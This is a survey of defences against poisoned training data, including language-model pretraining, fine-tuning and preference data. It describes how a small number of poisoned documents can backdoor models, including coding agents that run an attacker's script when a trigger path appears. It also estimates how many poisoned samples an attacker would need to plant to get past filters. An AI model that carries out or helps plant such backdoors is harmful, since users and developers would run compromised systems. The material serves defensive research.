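Overall accuracy can stay high while a filter removes nearly all of a small group. Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured which groups were affected in two datasets. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and water birds on land are the rarest combination. The other dataset contains celebrity faces labeled "blond" or "not blond", and blond men are the rarest group.

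They tested EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients (the changes they would make to the model) resemble few others. It removed the rarest honest group at about the same rate as the poison, and well-represented groups much more slowly. To measure the harm, they compared ordinary EPIc with a version that they prevented from removing underrepresented examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the protected version first:

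| Dataset and attack | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, backdoor | 95.5 → 95.0 | 59.0 → 55.8 |
| Birds, attack on one group | 94.6 → 94.2 | 59.1 → 55.3 |
| Birds, Gradient Matching | 95.8 → 94.6 | 50.2 → 43.5 |
| Faces, backdoor | 93.9 → 94.0 | 54.8 → 40.5 |

The results for the worst group varied by several points between runs, and there were only three runs of each, so only the drop on faces is clearly larger than the noise. Overall accuracy on faces didn't fall at all, so a defender who chose the threshold by overall accuracy would have missed the drop.

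Clustering also had difficulty separating poison from rare but honest data. GEORGE, a training method meant to help neglected groups, finds those groups by clustering each class's features, much as activation clustering does. On the bird dataset, its smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poison, 93.4% of the water birds on land and 12.5% of the images from well-represented groups. Discarding that cluster would remove nearly all the honest images of water birds on land along with the poison.

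GEORGE instead gives the cluster more weight, which helps the attacker. Just Train Twice, another method of this kind, repeats the examples that a first model gets wrong. On the faces, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time with this method, but only 0.3% of the time when the researchers kept the poison out of the repeated examples.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. Let μ_h be the average probability that a model gives to the correct label on a rare honest group, μ_p the average it gives to the attacker's label on mislabeled poison, and σ the standard deviation of both. Under their assumptions, a poisoned example has a higher loss than an honest one with probability above 1 − ε if

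σ ≤ √( 1/√(1 − ε) − 1 ) × (μ_h − μ_p) / 2

For ε = 0.1, the two averages must be about 8.6 standard deviations apart. With a gap that large, a method that gives extra weight to examples with high loss will select the poison before the rare group. But the probability in the theorem is also the AUC of a filter that uses loss to tell the poison from the rare group, so the same gap would let the filter remove the poison first. The argument against filtering therefore depends on the experiments, where EPIc removed the two groups at similar rates.

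*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) presents a detector that tracks each example's loss during training. The paper warns that the detector may flag examples from small classes more often because their losses are less stable.

A trusted sample could help, but only if it includes the rare group. If a subgroup makes up 1% of a class, a random sample of 30 examples misses it 74% of the time. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest choosing the sample so that every group is well represented, but this requires the defender to know the groups in advance.

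SCR harmed the target class more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on that class averaged 86.3% after filtering, compared with 89.9% when Yang and colleagues removed only the poison.

### What each approach costs

Training a model takes far more computing than scoring examples. For CLIP on CC3M, computing the local outlier scores takes about one GPU-hour, while training takes about 100. The defender has to train twice, once before scoring and once on the filtered data, so filtering roughly doubles the computing needed, although the defender can use the same scores to try several thresholds. Other scoring methods can be much slower. The outlier scores took about 15 minutes on four GPUs, while on the same GPUs ABL took 4.1 hours and Cognitive Distillation, which searches for the smallest part of each image that preserves the model's output, took 11.2 hours.

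A VAE needs relatively little compute for a generative model. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021), which uses VAEs to clean test inputs, points out that they are easier to train than generative adversarial networks and need only one pass per input.

Much of the effort in using trusted samples is human work. Han and colleagues list defences that need from 100 clean examples to 20% of the training set, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. De-Pois, the defence at the upper end of that range, had an accuracy of roughly 0.9, which fell to about 0.7 as the clean sample shrank toward 0.5%.

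The table compares the five approaches. Poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set unless it says otherwise.

| Approach | Labels and clean data | Poisoning rates | Computing cost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative: VAE that splits each class | Class labels; no clean data; a person checks a few flagged clips | Worked at about 1%, failed at about 0.1% | Train one VAE, then one pass per example | Very varied classes; details that the VAE discards |
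| Cluster-based: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Class labels; usually no clean data; the last two need an estimate or limit for the amount of poison | Activation clustering: about 10–33% of a class; SPECTRE: from about 2.5% of a class | Train one classifier; the analysis is usually cheap | Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch; scarce poison; unequal class sizes |
| Local density: k-dist, SLOF, DAO | No class labels or clean data; tested on captioned images | 0.01–5%, or 10% with more neighbors | Train CLIP, then about 1 GPU-hour for 2.3 million pairs | Varied genuine captions; some encoders; dense groups of poison |
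| Self-supervised: votes among neighbors or clusters, GSSD, VIBE | Class labels for the check; no clean data | Speech filter: 0.4–6%; VIBE: from 0.1%; GSSD failed at 0.1% | Train an extra encoder, unless a public one is suitable | Loud triggers; correct labels, for the votes; votes always discard clean data |
| Trusted-sample: SCR, ASSET, confusion training | SCR: class labels and about 30 clean examples per class; ASSET: about 1,000 clean images | SCR: 0.1–10% tested; ASSET: 0.05–50% | SCR: one classifier; the others need additional training | Poison in the trusted sample; honest groups missing from it; several targets, for SCR |

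### A benchmark of 16 defences

Most comparisons between detectors, including the tests of SCR and RPP, come from researchers promoting one of them. Abad and colleagues benchmarked 16 existing defences without introducing a new one, although four of the researchers had helped develop one of the 16, BAN. They tested the defences against five attacks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four network architectures and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, and included some runs without poison. About 2,800 experiments finished successfully, using more than 170 days of computing time.

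Spectral signatures often kept accuracy high but didn't stop the attacks. Incompatibility clustering had the same problem. On CIFAR-100, a simple patch attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time after this defence. The same method, under the name ISPL, was among the best in Khaddaj and colleagues' earlier comparison on CIFAR-10.

The number of classes may explain part of the difference. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If an attacker poisons 1% of the dataset and gives all the poisoned images one label, that class has about as many poisoned images as genuine ones. At 5%, poisoned images outnumber genuine ones five to one. Methods that treat poison as the minority in a class can't be expected to work at these rates, which would be manageable with ten classes.

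On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift, which selects a clean subset of the data, both stopped the attacks and preserved accuracy. Attack success was at most about 1%, and accuracy was roughly 66% to 80% across the four architectures. Every other defence left the attack working or reduced accuracy to almost nothing. But on CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift stopped the clean-label attack Narcissus only by reducing accuracy to single digits. Narcissus was also a weaker test on ImageNet, where even poisoning an entire class affects a smaller share of the dataset than the other attacks did.

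The defences that did best on the smaller datasets don't look for poisoned examples. On CIFAR-100, the best overall was NAD, which repairs a trained model. It kept accuracy between the mid-60s and mid-70s percent on convolutional networks, but attacks still succeeded about 25% of the time. The benchmark didn't include VAEs, local density scores or votes among self-supervised features, so the evidence for those methods still comes from their developers and the developers of competing methods.

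## Text and language-model training data

Researchers developed most of the detectors described so far for images or recorded speech. Many should also run on text classifiers, which have class labels and turn each sentence into a vector. Language models are a harder case because their pretraining corpus, the huge collection of mostly web text they first learn from, has no classes to inspect one at a time. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so every document supplies both the inputs and the answers.

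### Clustering sentences with CUBE

*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) runs two older detectors, spectral signatures and activation clustering, on BERT, an early language model that people often fine-tune to classify text. It also includes the detector DAN, which compares suspect sentences with a clean sample.

CUBE adapts activation clustering to text. Cui, Yuan and colleagues, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, introduced it in 2022 as a simple baseline with three steps:

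1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and record its last hidden state for each text.
2. Reduce these vectors to ten dimensions with UMAP and cluster them with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN.
3. For each label, keep the largest cluster and discard everything else.

Like activation clustering, CUBE needs no clean data but assumes that poisoned examples are a minority within each label. Cui and colleagues tested it at a 10% poisoning rate on SST-2, a set of 6,920 short passages from movie reviews labeled positive or negative. The table shows attack success in percent and how much each trigger changed the texts' average perplexity, which is higher for text that is less probable under a language model. ONION, another defence, deletes words that make a sentence improbable.

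| Trigger | Change in perplexity | No defence | ONION | CUBE | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +413 | 100 | 29.9 | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed sentence | −142 | 100 | 49.8 | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| Unusual grammar | −167 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 45.6 | 32.5 |
| Writing style | +228 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 22.4 | 29.0 |

CUBE came fairly close to perfect filtering, and accuracy stayed above 90%. The rates in the last column are high because even a model trained on clean data misclassifies about a fifth of the altered sentences.

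The perplexity figures show that likelihood can be misleading for text, as it is for images. Adding a fixed sentence or changing the grammar made the text more probable on average, so a filter that discards improbable text would tend to keep this poison. CUBE avoids this problem because it uses the trained classifier's representation of each text.

Later researchers have built on CUBE without always checking its output. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) uses CUBE to find suspicious examples, looks for words or structures that are unusually common among them, and trains the model to ignore these. If CUBE flags many clean examples, the defender may guess the wrong trigger. Chapagain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure CUBE's precision or recall, so their results evaluate only the pipeline as a whole.

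### 250 documents

Pretraining corpora are far larger than these datasets, and researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a corpus to poison it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and repeated every setting three times.

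Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

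The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus. If clean documents have the same average length, there are about 155 million of them, or 619,000 for every poisoned one. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 155,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones.

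A developer could accept losing 155,000 documents, since web filters routinely discard far more. The poison that gets through is a harder problem. If 250 poisoned documents have to survive, an attacker who expects a filter to catch 95% of them can plant 5,000, and one who expects it to catch 99% can plant 25,000, which is still only 0.016% of the corpus. A filter therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, unless it catches nearly all the poison or the attacker can't produce more.

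This particular poison should be easy to find, because hundreds of random tokens in a row are extremely improbable text. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure the effect during pretraining. They also continued training the language model Pythia on poison that made it switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behavior would need more poison and whether backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

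### Poisoned coding agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script from a fixed web address whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". Such a path can occur naturally on the victim's machine, so the attacker doesn't have to plant a trigger there.

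With 0.1% poison, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The agents almost never produced the command on ordinary requests, and the poison did not reduce their general abilities. The attack on the largest model still sometimes worked with 0.0005% poison, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used.

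The poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical text, such as a note in a software project's history that mentions the path and the command. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style from document to document, which worked better in most settings than imitating conversations between a user and an assistant. They point out that this also leaves defenders no conversation template to filter on. The malicious command stayed the same, so a defender could look for download commands that recur across unrelated pages. But genuine installation commands also recur, and an attacker might use many addresses.

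Attackers can also target later stages of training. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned post-training datasets and saved models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### What web filters let through

Developers already filter web text for length, language, repetition and apparent quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used simulated comments to estimate how often an attacker's comment on a web page would survive text extraction and these filters. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed all the filters. Together, these rates imply that an inserted comment would survive on about 0.13% of the sampled pages.

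At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments. Moderation and login requirements would raise the number of comments needed. The filters kept only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, removing them nearly as often as poisoned pages, so they were not selectively removing poison.

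Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, a step similar to image purification. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. A good rewrite should keep a page's content, which includes claims written in normal prose.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied real poison from Poison Fountain, a project that serves faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. Of the code samples they examined, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic. A public pipeline for cleaning code kept 93.6% of these samples and 95.0% of genuine code.

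They also studied tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Filters kept 16.4% of that text, but 91.9% once they added a period to the end of each paragraph. The public web archive Common Crawl had already stored 564 documents from three such poisoning or tarpit sites, and one tarpit page had reached FineWeb, the dataset that Hu and colleagues used as their source of clean text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these pipelines check a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

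### Gradients of fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, often a few thousand examples, so a defender can spend more time analyzing each one. An attacker may not need many poisoned examples here either. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, and found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success.

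CUBE works less well on fine-tuning data for models that write answers. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), CUBE caught nearly all the poisoned examples in four question-answering datasets but also flagged many clean ones. The paper proposes GraCeFul, a method that clusters examples by their gradients, the changes they would make to the model.

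Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, also use gradients but score each example separately. They take the gradient of the model's output layer, which is a matrix, and compute its 16 largest singular values σ₁ to σ₁₆. These measure how strong the change is in each of 16 independent directions. The score is their normalized entropy,

H = −(1 / ln 16) Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ / Σ σ

The score is 0 if the whole change lies in one direction and 1 if all 16 directions are equally strong. With only four directions, for example, singular values of 8, 1, 1 and 0 give a score of 0.46, and values of 3, 3, 2 and 2 give 0.99. GradSentry flags examples with high scores. Zhao and colleagues reason that the model has to learn both the normal task and the attacker's rule from a poisoned example, which spreads the change over more directions.

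They compared the methods using Llama-2-7B and a poisoning rate of 10%. These are the results for a rare-word trigger, with precision worked out from the F1 scores they report:

| Dataset (examples) | CUBE: poison caught / precision | GraCeFul: poison caught / precision | GradSentry: poison caught / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA (3,401) | 100% / 35% | 88.5% / 100% | 100% / 56% |
| FreebaseQA (5,000) | 100% / 25% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.6% |
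| CoQA (5,000) | 100% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| NQ (5,000) | 100% / 55% | 99.4% / 100% | 100% / 95% |

GraCeFul missed about 39 of the 340 poisoned examples in WebQA, yet the attack no longer worked after filtering. GradSentry caught every poisoned example at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, although its precision was lower at low rates. On unpoisoned data, it flagged an average of 3% of examples, compared with 21% for GraCeFul and 27% for CUBE. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

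All four attacks in these tests added the same phrase to the end of the answer, inviting the reader to click a link. Each token in an answer adds a term to the gradient, so a longer answer can spread the gradient over more directions. GradSentry may therefore be partly detecting answer length. Zhao and colleagues designed an attack to lower the score by adding harmless sentences to the question and putting part of the correct answer before the link, but GradSentry still caught every poisoned example. A better test would be an attack that replaces one short answer with another.

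Zhao and colleagues have not tested GradSentry on pretraining data, where its threshold would be hard to set. The method normally places the threshold in the gap between two peaks in the scores, but 250 poisoned documents among 155 million would not form a visible peak. It would then use its default of 0.7, although the best threshold in their tests ranged from about 0.7 to 0.8 depending on the model. GraCeFul would be even harder to use at this scale, because the number of comparisons between examples grows with the square of the dataset's size.

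### Looking for a known trait

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, rank fine-tuning examples by how much they push a model toward a trait that the defender names, such as "evil" or flattery. The trait corresponds to a direction v in the model's internal activations. The simplest score is v · a(x, y), where a(x, y) is the activation for question x with training answer y. A slower version subtracts the activation for the answer the model would already have given:

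v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

Here y′ is the model's own answer. Including it avoids flagging examples that would teach the model little because they resemble what it already does. The full method, Concept Influence, uses gradients to estimate how each example changes the strength of the trait.

Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets that were each half harmless and half harmful. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the unwanted trait, and Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The simplest score was often competitive with standard influence estimates and about 20 times as fast, taking 57 seconds instead of 1,161 seconds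 for 1,000 examples.

The datasets contained no hidden triggers, so these results don't show how well the scores find backdoors. The scores could plausibly help if the poisoned answers are openly harmful, because the harm is visible in the training example even when it doesn't show in the finished model's normal behavior. But the defender has to know what to look for, since a direction for "evil" might not flag a command that installs software.

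### Preference data

After fine-tuning, developers often train a model on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labeled. An attacker can switch the labels or add pairs that reward bad answers when a trigger is present. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to create a backdoor. *SAFER* proposes inspecting preference data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret.

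Ordinary outlier scores have done poorly on poisoned preference data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tests several on preferences for image generators, where each example pairs two pictures for the same written prompt. The best score measured how far the preferred picture's embedding lay from the average, adjusted for the normal variation in each direction. Its AUC was 0.81, but it caught only 23.8% of the poison at a false positive rate of 5%. An isolation forest on the same embeddings did worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.42. Comparing the embeddings of the two pictures did little better than chance. The poison is in the relationship between the prompt and the two pictures, so neither picture has to be unusual by itself.

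*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, gives an attacker no preference labels to corrupt. But it doesn't necessarily remove earlier poison. When Hu and colleagues used it as their last training step, the success rate of the attack on their largest agent went from 91.3% to 92.7%.

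### Traits that pass through harmless data

A filter that inspects training examples can work only if something in them reveals the problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where such a filter would fail, which they called subliminal learning. They told one language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned another model on the numbers. Although the data never mentioned cats, the second model sometimes named cats as its favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers have also found it with smaller open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

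The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, training all the weights might avoid the effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether the explanation applies to the GPT results.

A person or a language model checking the numbers for references to cats would find nothing to remove. Outlier filters may have no clean majority to keep, as with unlearnable images, because the same model wrote all the examples and the trait may be spread thinly across them. Scores based on gradients or activations don't depend on visible content, so they might detect a shift shared across the examples, but the defender would need a comparison set of numbers from a model without the trait. It may be more practical to record which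 model generated each dataset and to test that model for unwanted traits.

### Which methods researchers have tried on text

Most of the image and speech methods apparently have no published tests on text. Local outlier scores come closest because they have been tested on captioned images. Even there, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports that an earlier detector for CLIP, apparently the one by Huang and colleagues, caught an average of only 7.4% of the poisoned samples across 19 datasets.

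| Approach | Tests on text | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | BERT classifiers; spectral signatures also on models of code | Four text classification datasets |
| CUBE | BERT classifiers; question answering with 7-billion-parameter models | Up to 108,000 news items |
| Comparison with a clean sample | DAN on BERT classifiers; no apparent test of SCR or ASSET | Four text classification datasets |
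| Gradients: GraCeFul and GradSentry | Question answering | Up to 5,000 examples |
| Activation directions: Concept Influence and its faster versions | Fine-tuning data with harmful answers | Timed on 1,000 examples |
| Local outlier scores | Captioned images only | 2.3 million pairs |
| VAEs that split each class | No apparent test | – |
| Label-free features with neighbor votes, GSSD or VIBE | No apparent test | – |

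The 13-billion-parameter model was backdoored with only 250 poisoned documents. Its training corpus was more than 1,000 times the size of the largest text dataset in the table.
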